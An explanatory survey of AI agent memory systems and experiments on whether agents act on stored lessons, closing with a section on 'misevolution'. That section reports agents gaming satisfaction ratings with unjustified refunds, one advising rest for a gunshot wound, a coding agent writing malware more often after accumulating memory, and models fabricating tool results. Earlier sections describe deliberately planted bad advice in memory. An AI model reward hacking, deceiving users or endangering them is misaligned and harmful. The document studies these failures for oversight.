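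The same model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task with the whole playbook in its context. As the Reflector, it reads the trajectory and any feedback, works out what went right or wrong, and tags the entries involved as helpful, harmful or neutral. As the Curator, it compares this diagnosis with the playbook and writes entries only for what is missing. Ordinary code then appends the new entries and updates the tag counts. It also compares the entries' embeddings and merges near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context. A developer can build the playbook in up to five passes over a set of training tasks and then freeze it, or let the agent update it as it works.

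Zhang, Hu and colleagues published prompts that let the Curator add entries but not change or delete them. They mention that the program could filter out entries tagged as harmful, but Pham and colleagues ran ACE in a mode that removes only duplicates. A wrong entry can therefore stay in the playbook, and the agent reads it before every task.

This invented playbook belongs to an agent that books train tickets for a company's staff.

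| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | Book the cheapest train, except for a wheelchair user, who needs a train with a free wheelchair space even if it costs more. |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Check the traveller's calendar before choosing a departure time. |

The agent books a cheap journey with six minutes to change trains, and the traveller misses the connection. The Reflector identifies the short time between trains as the cause, and the Curator writes "Allow at least fifteen minutes for each change." The program appends this as entry 3 and leaves the exception for wheelchair users in entry 1, word for word.

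After the next task, a model rewrites the whole playbook instead: "Book the cheapest train that fits the traveller's calendar and allows at least fifteen minutes for each change." The new version is sensible but omits the exception, so the next wheelchair user may end up on a train with no space. A reviewer who saw only this version would have no reason to suspect the omission. The same could happen when a product reorganises its memory on a schedule, as Claude does. ACE makes such losses less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the agent had also stored "Book the cheapest train" as a separate entry, the program might merge it with entry 1 and keep the shorter wording.

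### Adding instead of rewriting

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared ACE, which makes small additions to its playbook, with a version that rewrote the playbook in full. On AppWorld's standard test, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks with no memory, 67.3% with full rewriting, and 76.2% with ACE. Most of the gain therefore depended on adding to the playbook instead of rewriting it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared several update rules on the ARC-AGI puzzles, again with GPT-5.4.

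| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The second row is the closest to ACE, and it is only 6.8 points better than rewriting. Hiding the old entries from the model while it wrote new ones added another twenty points. The researchers attribute this to early mistakes in the memory, which influence the lessons the model writes later. They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but in this table, showing the model its old entries did more harm. The table also suggests that it is valuable to be able to delete entries, which ACE's Curator cannot do.

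The last row casts some doubt on whether an agent needs written lessons. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 79% with an ACE playbook built without correct answers, and 90% with the raw trajectories in its context. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79%, 73% and 92% in the same three conditions. On AppWorld, however, Haiku did better with ACE (74%) than with raw trajectories (66%). Suzgun and colleagues had also found raw history much worse than curated notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 26.7% on the mathematics exam with its full history in context and 50.0% with notes. Newer models may make better use of long records, but raw trajectories still can't accumulate in the context forever.

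### Results with and without correct answers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, on AppWorld and two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, the model sorts items in company filings into 139 categories. In Formula, it calculates financial quantities. GEPA, one of the methods compared, repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. The second column shows whether the method had correct answers to learn from. All scores are percentages.

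| Method | Correct answers | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, harder | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 63.7 | 41.5 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | yes | 64.9 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, frozen | yes | 76.2 | 57.3 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, frozen | no | 75.0 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, live | yes | not reported | not reported | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, live | no | 65.5 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
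| ACE, live | yes | not reported | not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, live | no | 69.6 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The live version of ACE had the advantage of starting AppWorld with a playbook built from training tasks. When it started with an empty playbook, it scored 67.9% on the standard tasks and 61.4% on the harder ones. The researchers mention no such advantage for Dynamic Cheatsheet, so in a fair comparison ACE probably leads by about nine points on the harder tasks, rather than fourteen.

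ACE hardly needed correct answers on AppWorld, where faulty code often produces an error message that the Reflector can use. A wrong label in FiNER produces no such message. Without correct answers, the frozen playbook's gain there shrank from 7.6 points to 0.4, and the live playbook lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback can pollute the playbook. On Formula, ACE did well even without answers, perhaps because the model can recheck a calculation more easily than a label.

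They also instructed the Reflector to give harmful advice on FiNER. When it did so at every update, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% without memory. With harmful advice only at every fifth update, accuracy was 76.1%, just 2.2 points lower than with none. Occasional bad entries apparently do little harm when correct answers support the other entries. The experiment provides less evidence about a Reflector that makes the same plausible mistake every time.

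Small additions are also faster and cheaper to produce than full rewrites. On FiNER, ACE took about an hour and a half to update its memory live, at a cost of $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70. On AppWorld, ACE built its playbook in 2.6 hours, while GEPA took 15 hours.

An agent with a playbook costs more to run than one without, because it reads the whole playbook at every step. In a test on AppWorld, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task with a playbook and about 172,000 without. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and with GPT-5.1 this discount cut ACE's input costs by 82.6%. An agent without a playbook would get a discount too, so the saving doesn't mean that the longer context is nearly free.

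### Replications and criticisms in 2026

Pham and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test of ACE. They used three open-weight models on AppWorld, ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, in eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. For each combination, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. The first playbook helped in five combinations, made little difference in two and lowered the score by more than five points in four.

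The order of the tasks and the randomness of the model's replies could determine whether a playbook helped or hurt. On AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 78.4% of the time with no playbook. With three playbooks made by the same procedure, it scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%. For those playbooks, the Reflector received the result of every test on the agent's work. When it received only an overall pass or fail for each task, the average score over three playbooks was 19.2%, and the worst was 69.6 points below the score without a playbook.

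For example, the playbook contained an over-general rule to always supply a non-empty answer. An AppWorld agent ends each task with a command that can include an answer, but the benchmark's instructions are to leave the answer out when the task doesn't call for one. With rules like this in its context, the agent gave an answer in 69.0% of the tasks that needed none, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but no evidence that the task would have passed if the agent had ended it differently.

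The counts are therefore a poor guide to which entries to keep. To measure the effects of entries, Pham and colleagues sorted them into groups and included each group at random in practice tasks. Across 81 groups, the helpful tags had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the measured effect. When they used such measurements to choose what the agent read, average success was 67.2%, compared with 54.4% without a playbook and 51.2% with whole ACE playbooks.

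These results contradict the original ones less than they seem to, because Pham and colleagues used much smaller models than DeepSeek-V3.1, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues had warned that ACE needs a reasonably strong Reflector. But the original gains don't carry over to every model. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ACE without access to correct answers changed AppWorld success by −1 point with Qwen3.5-27B, 0 with GPT-5.4-mini and +6 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

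Other tests are more favourable. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compared runs of a trained agent that kept its playbook edits with runs that discarded them. Keeping the edits helped on AppWorld and two coding benchmarks, but on the code-breaking game Mastermind the benefit faded after three rounds. *SEAGym* (2026) found that the procedures ACE passes on are useful but often fall short of what the task requires. For example, the agent learns to check that its output file exists and has the right format, but not that the contents are correct.

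Going back to retrieval doesn't solve the problem either. Pham and colleagues showed the agent only the entries most similar to its task, up to 40% of the playbook. With the harmful AppWorld playbooks, this raised the average from 19.2% to 35.2%, still less than half of what the agent achieved without a playbook. With useful WebShop playbooks, it lowered the score from 60.3 to 45.3. Retrieval limits how many tasks a bad entry affects, but it also withholds some good general advice. *RIZZ* (2026) proposes a compromise that gives the agent separate playbooks for different families of tasks and a global one for lessons that have proved useful across families.

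### The Experience-Guided Reasoner

ACE changes the advice an agent reads but keeps the steps of acting, reflecting and curating fixed. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats those steps as one option among many and lets an agent revise the method for building the document. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

The Experience-Guided Reasoner, or EGUR, goes further and uses memory to change how the system solves each problem. In *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies* (Stein, Trager and colleagues, 2025), one model call, the Guide, receives the problem and the whole memory, which holds successful programs and general notes. The Guide then writes several short programs, five in the main tests. Each program specifies which model calls to make, their instructions and tools, how random the replies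 should be, and when to repeat a step or stop. The system runs all the programs and answers with the result of the first. A verifier marks each result right or wrong, and another model call, the Consolidator, compares the programs' success and cost, then adds or deletes memory entries.

In one test, EGUR had to count objects described in a text. It learned to remove the code interpreter, even though the task involved adding up many numbers, and to make a single model call with detailed instructions. On one problem, the program from before training cost $0.166 and gave a wrong answer, while the later program cost $0.062 and gave the right one. After training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 99.3% on new counting problems with EGUR and 90.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which cost about a hundred times as much to run. These costs exclude updates to the memory.

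Results with other models were worse. With Qwen3-Next-80B, training lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 45.0% on new logic puzzles and from 60.0% to 37.0% on new counting problems. EGUR also had a verifier throughout, and for most tasks the verifier had access to the correct answers. Stein and colleagues leave open whether weaker feedback, such as a model's judgement, would be enough.

A developer can read each program the Guide writes in EGUR before it runs and see exactly which tools the agent will have. It's much harder to predict how an agent will interpret a page of advice. But mistakes in EGUR's memory can also do more damage. A bad entry in ACE might lead an agent to skip a check, whereas one in EGUR might lead the Guide to leave the check out of the program.

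## Experiments on whether agents act on their stored lessons

Many people prefer written memory, such as an ACE playbook or a list of ReasoningBank entries, because developers can read it, unlike what training stores in a model's weights. Lorica (2026) says in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that external memory is easier to inspect, correct and roll back. A reviewer can search the entries for anything about payments, compare this week's memory with last week's, and delete a sentence that looks wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) relies on this readability. Its agent keeps everything it learns about a game in a directory of scripts and notes, so researchers can follow what it has learned without access to the model.

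The argument is right about the text, but an overseer mostly wants to know what the agent will do. An entry explains an action only if the program stored and retrieved it, the agent followed it, and the agent would have acted differently without it. The last two conditions are easy to confuse. An agent that reads "check the calendar" and then checks the calendar has followed the entry, but it might have checked anyway. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that accurate storage doesn't guarantee retrieval, and that an agent can still ignore or misapply what the program retrieves.

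### Is the lesson stored?

Some agents store nothing, even when storing lessons would clearly improve their scores. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a stream of 200 grid puzzles built from 25 hidden rules. Each rule came up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. Agents lost one point for each worked example of the rule they requested and for each wrong answer, and the full budget of sixteen for an unsolved puzzle. An agent that remembered a rule could therefore solve later puzzles built from it without losing points.

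The researchers ran several models in prime-agent, a program that gives a model tools and a memory. Prime-agent discards a session's memory entries when the session ends unless the model marks them as global. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, never did so in 600 sessions, although its instructions explained the option and stated that puzzles would recur. GLM-5.3 Flash saved 106 entries covering all 25 rules, with up to nine for a single rule.

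A stored lesson can look sensible and still be harmful. In an early experiment described in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to list the software repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. On three related tasks where such repositories did exist, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts. A later version of the system stored a procedure instead, which was to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. All 24 attempts then succeeded. A reviewer would probably have approved both lessons. The researchers had changed the lesson-writing process in two ways, so they can't say which change produced the better lesson.

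Deleting one entry may not remove a lesson that has been copied elsewhere, as with the map routine in Agent Workflow Memory. The game-playing agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* carries a rule to the next level by writing it out again, and abandons the script that established it.

### Is it retrieved?

The clearest retrieval failure comes from GLM-5.3 Flash's memory in Continual-ARC. At the start of each puzzle, prime-agent listed at most six entries, chosen before the puzzle was known. On 154 occasions, GLM encountered a rule it had already written down, but the list included that rule on only 40 of them.

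| GLM-5.3 Flash on returning rules | Examples bought per puzzle | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stored and shown (40 puzzles) | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| Rule stored but not shown (114 puzzles) | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| Memory wiped before every puzzle | 2.29 | 24.7% |

When the list left out the rule, the agent did hardly better than one with no memory. It could have searched the memory itself, but it searched or read it on only 43 of the 154 occasions. The comparison wasn't randomised, since a rule with nine entries presumably had a better chance of appearing on the list, but only a large difference in difficulty would explain a gap of this size. Someone who read only the memory would have concluded that the agent knew all 25 rules.

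In a second experiment, Lenton and colleagues kept the writer of the notes the same and changed how the notes were delivered. GLM played the stream and left tested programs and notes for Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model. The researchers then measured how much Qwen saved on familiar rules, as a share of what it spent without a memory. Qwen saved 1% when only GLM had instructions on organising the files, 34% when Qwen was also told how to find and use the programs, and 64% when the researchers put all 71 files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's context.

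Leaving retrieval to the agent is risky in ordinary programming too, because the agent may never look at relevant advice in its memory. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, stored four relevant notes for a coding agent and gave it memory tools and guidance on using them. The agent never consulted the notes in 114 turns. In two other runs, software inserted an index of the notes automatically, and the agent began using the memory almost at once. These are single runs, and the agent completed its task every time, whether or not it used the notes.

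### Does the agent follow it?

The best-known evidence that agents follow their memories concerns past cases, not written advice. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each stores past tasks with its own outputs and retrieves the most similar ones as examples. The researchers found a pattern they call experience-following: the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output.

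The correlation doesn't prove that the agents copy, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment with the driving agent. They retrieved the same past cases but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the content of the examples affected the agent.

This tendency lets errors spread, much as a wrong date for a first purchase could in ReasoningBank. The agent copies a bad case, the program stores the copy, and the agent then has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. In the driving tests, the gap between the ordinary agent and the one with corrected examples grew over time when the program stored every attempt, but closed when it stored only attempts that were close enough to the correct answer.

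The researchers compared several rules for adding and deleting cases. The strict judge, which stands in for a human reviewer, compares each output with the correct answer. The weaker judge is a language model that does not see the correct answer. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial cases | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
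| Add every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what the weaker judge accepts | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Also delete by the weaker judge | 32.04 | 34.02 | 53.08 |
| Add what the strict judge accepts | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| Also delete by the strict judge | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing in all three settings, though only barely for network attacks. The deletion rule in the table depends on how well the agent did after each retrieval of a case. If the program has retrieved a case f times, and the judge scored the resulting attempts u₁ to u_f, it deletes the case when

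f > n and (u₁ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

With n = 5 and β = 0.5, for example, the program would delete a case that it had retrieved eight times with three successes, since 3/8 is below 0.5. It would keep a case that had failed in its only retrieval, because one retrieval is too few to judge it by. Deletion removes some cases that look relevant but don't help. But with the weaker judge, it lowered the success rate on network attacks by more than seven points, probably because it removed good cases.

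When the program also deleted cases it rarely retrieved, the hospital agent scored 42.88% with 248 cases, compared with 38.89% with 1,012 cases and no deletion. The smaller memory is also easier for an overseer to review. But the best results depend on a judge that has the correct answers, and deployed agents seldom have access to such a judge.

Even when an agent opens a correct entry, that entry may not determine what the agent does. In Continual-ARC, Qwen opened a correct program before buying any examples in 22 games, but solved only 14 of them without buying any. In two of the other eight, it ran the program on a grid it had copied incorrectly.

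### Did the lesson cause the action?

Testing whether an entry causes an action requires changing the entry and keeping everything else the same. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this with four systems: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory (a shared memory for teams of agents). They tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks.

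They altered two kinds of memory. Raw experience consists of past trajectories, and condensed experience consists of lessons written from them. For raw experience, they deleted the content but left the heading, shuffled the steps, or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks. For condensed experience, they again deleted the content but left the heading, garbled parts of the text, or substituted irrelevant remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." In the most extreme version, they replaced the lessons with rows of dots and symbols.

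Changing the trajectories usually hurt performance badly, but changing the lessons usually had little effect. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, G-Memory with a large Qwen3 model succeeded 78.4% of the time. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when irrelevant trajectories replaced the human-written examples, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons. The contrast also appeared in smaller and larger models.

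ReasoningBank gives its agent lessons but no trajectories, so trajectories can't distract the agent from the lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on WebArena, but replacing them with garbled lessons, irrelevant lessons or rows of symbols worked about as well as keeping the real ones. The benefit therefore apparently didn't come from what the lessons contained. One possible explanation is ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss every entry before every action, which may make the agent think longer whatever the entries contain.

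Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak effect. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action. Models also seem to give more weight to the task in progress than to retrieved lessons, which the researchers inferred from how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output. Finally, the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks. On two sets of factual questions, altering the trajectories also made little difference.

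The study's main weakness is that it mostly measures task success rather than the agent's actions. A lesson can change many actions without changing the success rate if it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The study's failure cases show lessons changing actions. In one, an agent looking for Anker chargers in an online shop recalled advice about incomplete search results and told the user that the shop had none. Without the memory, it submitted the search properly and found several. The results therefore show that the average benefit often doesn't depend on the lessons' content, but they don't show that agents ignore their lessons.

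In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) examined agents' actions and found that agents readily follow written advice. They chose 77 WebArena tasks where earlier advice had affected the outcome, and wrote plausible but wrong advice that mentioned real buttons and links on the site. The agent's first action matched the bad advice in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the agent's model. A language model judged whether the actions matched, and also saw what the agent did without the advice. In the cases where Qwen3.5-27B followed the bad advice, its success rate fell from 49.0% without the advice to 23.5% with it.

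They then built 231 longer tasks, without selecting them by how agents responded to memory. Good advice raised four models' success rates by 25 to 31 percentage points, and bad advice lowered them by 10 to 26 points. Advice about a different task changed success rates by less than three points. The good and bad versions had matching lengths and formats, so the difference must come from their content. A warning to verify before acting reduced one model's loss from bad advice by 17.2 points, but also reduced its gain from good advice by 11.0 points.

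These results conflict less than they seem to. An agent can't follow symbols, so it falls back on its own abilities, but plausible bad advice gives it something definite to do. The advice in *The Compliance Trap* was also written for the task at hand, whereas an agent's own lessons are often general. In *SkillCenter* (2026), written skills found by keyword search never beat a placebo of irrelevant text of the same length. But when a task depended on conventions that only one skill explained, that skill could be decisive. An entry probably matters most when it contains something specific that the model doesn't know.

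Other studies suggest that form and timing matter too. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared condensed skills with workflows made from the same trajectories, and agents did about six points better with the skills. The skills helped mostly by keeping the agent to a procedure and seldom by supplying missing knowledge, which fits poorly with *SkillCenter*. In a follow-up to their first study, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues let agents request lessons while reasoning, which worked better than supplying lessons once or at every step. Performance fell when the researchers withheld lessons at the points where agents had asked for them. However, Saha's agent never asked, and AdaMEM's agent did better when the program decided for it, so agents can't yet reliably judge when to ask.

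### An audit that reverses one entry

A developer can run a small version of these experiments on a single entry. Suppose a customer-service agent has the entry "Ask for the order number before proposing a remedy." The developer writes an opposite entry, "Propose a remedy before asking for the order number," and has the agent answer a typical message about a broken kettle 100 times with each version. The developer also tests an unrelated entry of the same length and no entry at all.

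| Entry in the context | Runs in which the agent asked for the number first |
|---|---|
| Original | 82 of 100 |
| Opposite | 31 of 100 |
| Unrelated | 75 of 100 |
| None | 74 of 100 |

Reversing the entry changed the rate by 51 percentage points. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which is 0.06 here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 39 to 63 points, and the agent clearly uses the entry faithfully in this situation. But the original entry beats no entry by only eight points, with an interval from −3 to 19. The model mostly asks for the number anyway. Deleting the entry might change nothing, while a faulty update that reversed it would change a lot. An overseer needs both comparisons, because the first measures how much power the text has over the agent and the second measures what the current text contributes.

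If the opposite entry had given 79 out of 100, the developer couldn't conclude that the agent ignores the entry, because the interval for the difference would run from −8 to 14 points. The developer would need about a thousand runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points at these rates. The agent might also reject the opposite advice as obviously foolish but still rely on the original.

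For this test, the developer should place the entry in the context directly, since rewording it may change its embedding and stop the program from retrieving it. A separate test can check retrieval. Both runs have to use a frozen copy of the memory, or the first may affect the second. The developer also needs to change near-duplicates together. If GLM had nine entries for one rule and the developer reversed only one, the other eight might keep the agent's behaviour the same. The developer should choose which action to count before seeing any results, as *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) did with robots. The unrelated entry in the table checks whether any extra text would have changed the action.

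Testing every combination of entries is impractical, because even twenty entries have more than a million subsets. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore estimates the effects of individual memories from a few targeted tests, and selects those that improve the answer instead of those most similar to the question. A developer could also limit testing by auditing only entries about payments, private data or other areas where a wrong action could do serious harm.

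### What an overseer can learn by reading

Reading the memory is a good way to find lessons that should not be there. If an entry recommends skipping an identity check, the overseer should delete it without waiting for an audit, because deleting it has almost no downside. Reading also shows what has changed since the last review and whether the agent has stored anything.

A memory with no alarming entries is much weaker evidence that the agent will behave well. The "N/A" lesson was reasonable advice, and its harm appeared only when the agent used it. The effect of an entry also depends on where the program retrieves it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a rule for repairing answers helped on the family of tasks it came from but caused losses when the program retrieved it everywhere. The agent's behaviour also depends on habits of the model that no entry describes.

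An overseer should therefore have both the memory and a log of which entries the agent received before each action. The log would have revealed the missing rules in Continual-ARC immediately. To find out what the agent would have done with a different entry, someone still has to change the entry and run the agent again.

The ability to reverse one sentence in a text file and measure the result may be a better argument for written memory than readability, since a single lesson can't easily be reversed in a set of weights. For now, though, written memory can be less effective than fine-tuning. In Continual-ARC, fine-tuning Qwen on GLM's replies reduced its spending on unfamiliar puzzles by 29%, while GLM's notes and programs gave Qwen no measurable saving on them.

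## The refund experiment: how accumulated experience weakened safety

An agent can become less safe even if its strategy memory contains only accurate records of what worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, in which an agent's own learning takes it in a direction nobody intended, with undesirable or harmful results. It can happen without an attacker or harmful training data.

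### One refund and one high rating

In the best-known experiment, language models play a customer, a customer-service agent and an evaluator. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, plays both the customer and the agent. Each round starts with one sentence from the customer, who either describes a problem, such as a book with torn pages, or asks about a company policy. The agent receives this sentence, its memory of earlier rounds and a record of how often each action has succeeded so far. It then chooses an action, such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and writes a reply. The evaluator gives the reply a score and a comment, which the program stores.

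Shao and colleagues ran the simulation for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test queries and measured its unsafe rate, the share of queries on which it made an inappropriate decision, such as an unjustified refund. The agent's safety was stable at first and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings and came to prefer refunds whatever the customer had written.

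The success rates help explain how one event could matter so much. Suppose the agent has explained a policy forty times, received thirty high ratings, and never issued a refund. It then issues one, and the customer is delighted. Explanations now have a success rate of 75% and refunds 100%, so an agent that picks the action with the best record will pick refunds. METRO's scoring rule, which allows for small samples, would have given refunds 0.21 and explanations 0.60. The counts in this example are invented, and the researchers don't report the real ones. Once the agent switches to refunds, each well-rated refund adds another success to the memory, much as copied errors spread between entries in the driving experiments.

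This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one run, and with ten test queries the unsafe rate can only move in steps of ten points. The researchers also didn't delete the refund from the memory and rerun the later rounds, which would have shown whether it caused the collapse. The instructions they published for the evaluator describe a different scenario, in which a customer shopping for a drone gives a high score only if the salesperson lies about the drone. They may have printed the wrong instructions, but readers still can't check how the refund earned its rating.

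### Forty hand-written histories

Shao and colleagues wrote forty cases for a repeatable test, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case contains three successful past interactions, three failed ones, and a new query. The agent's instructions define success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

In one service case, refunds have succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. When a new customer asks about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunds their latest order. In a medical case, users whom the agent had sent to hospital left furious reviews because their symptoms turned out to be harmless. When a new user has been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests rest, deep breathing and water, explaining that recommending emergency care has a success rate of only 1%. Such reviews are also biased, because patients who die after false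 reassurance can't leave them.

The researchers call this behaviour deployment-time reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, and here the agent does it while in use, without any training. The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field led to an unsafe choice in one of three runs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
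|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |

No model made an unsafe choice without a memory. With one, the models made unsafe choices in 68% of cases on average in this run, but GPT-5 did so in 35% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 57.5%. The paper states that leading models, including these two, made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases, which is true of the average but not of either model.

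Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes in medicine and finance make a model's safety training more likely to override the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, and explained that the danger outweighed the poor ratings for such advice. But the seven models made unsafe choices in 50 of 70 medical cases, not far below the 56 of 70 in sales, so high stakes can't be the whole explanation.

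The hand-written histories make the experiment easy to control but also extreme. Few real companies would find that explaining a policy satisfies only 2% of customers. The results show how models respond to a badly skewed record, but they show little about how often a real memory becomes that skewed. The definition of success also pushes the agent towards high ratings, but the agents without a memory had the same definition, so it can't by itself explain the unsafe choices.

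A more serious problem is that the judge was asked whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision. An agent with an empty memory can hardly fail that test, so the rate of zero without memory is weaker evidence than it looks. The judgements of agents with a memory seem sound. Doctoral students with expertise in AI safety assessed the same responses, and their count of unsafe ones differed from Gemini's by at most two for any model. Gemini's ratings of its own responses weren't lenient either. It counted 39 as unsafe, and the students counted 40.

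### A coding agent that refused less

In the coding experiment, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a system that writes strategies from its past attempts at programming tasks, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. Its memory contained no customer ratings. The agent worked through fifty ordinary bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious software, such as ransomware and spyware, from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

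Without the memory, the agent refused all but one of the requests (99.4%). With the memory, it refused 54.4%. An attack counted as successful if the agent wrote working malicious code, and the success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. The other 40 responses with the memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The tests with and without the memory also had different instructions. Without the memory, the agent was given a single sentence describing it as a helpful coding assistant. With the memory, the researchers also told it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task, and that instruction may itself make a refusal less likely. The context was also much longer, and the researchers didn't test other text of the same length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the strategies from those of the instruction and the extra text.

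The researchers found a similar drop in refusals with a different memory system. Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the malicious requests before it accumulated a memory and 11.9% afterwards. The model started at 36.3% in a separate experiment on the same benchmark. Details of the set-up can therefore apparently change the refusal rate by ten points, but they don't as easily explain a drop of 34 points.

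In a smaller test of honesty, the researchers gave two models thirty tasks with tools that didn't work and counted how often the models made up a result. With a memory of about 1,300 past plans, GPT-4.1 made up results in 70% of cases, up from 60%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B in 73.3%, up from 63.3%. Each increase is three tasks and could be chance.

### Calling memories references

Shao and colleagues propose that both the refunds and the malicious code result from agents relying on what worked before without considering whether it suits the present case. In the refund example, the agent applies the best-rated action to a customer who only wants information. In the coding example, every stored success ended with the agent doing what the user asked, so the memory contains no examples of declining a task.

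If the agent relies too much on its memory, telling it to rely less should help. The researchers added a statement that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent had to decide independently from the current context. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Malicious requests that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
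| Unsafe choices in the forty cases, average | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

The statement recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points of refusals that the coding agent had lost. It did not measurably reduce performance, since the agent still completed 60% of the fifty bug fixes. But the researchers combined it with warnings suited to the situation, such as a reminder about safety when writing code, so the wording about references may not explain all of the recovery. Even with the statement and the warnings, the agents made unsafe choices in half of the forty cases. The researchers say that the remedy treats only the symptoms, and they propose training models to resist bad advice from memory.

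### Harmless tasks, with length held constant

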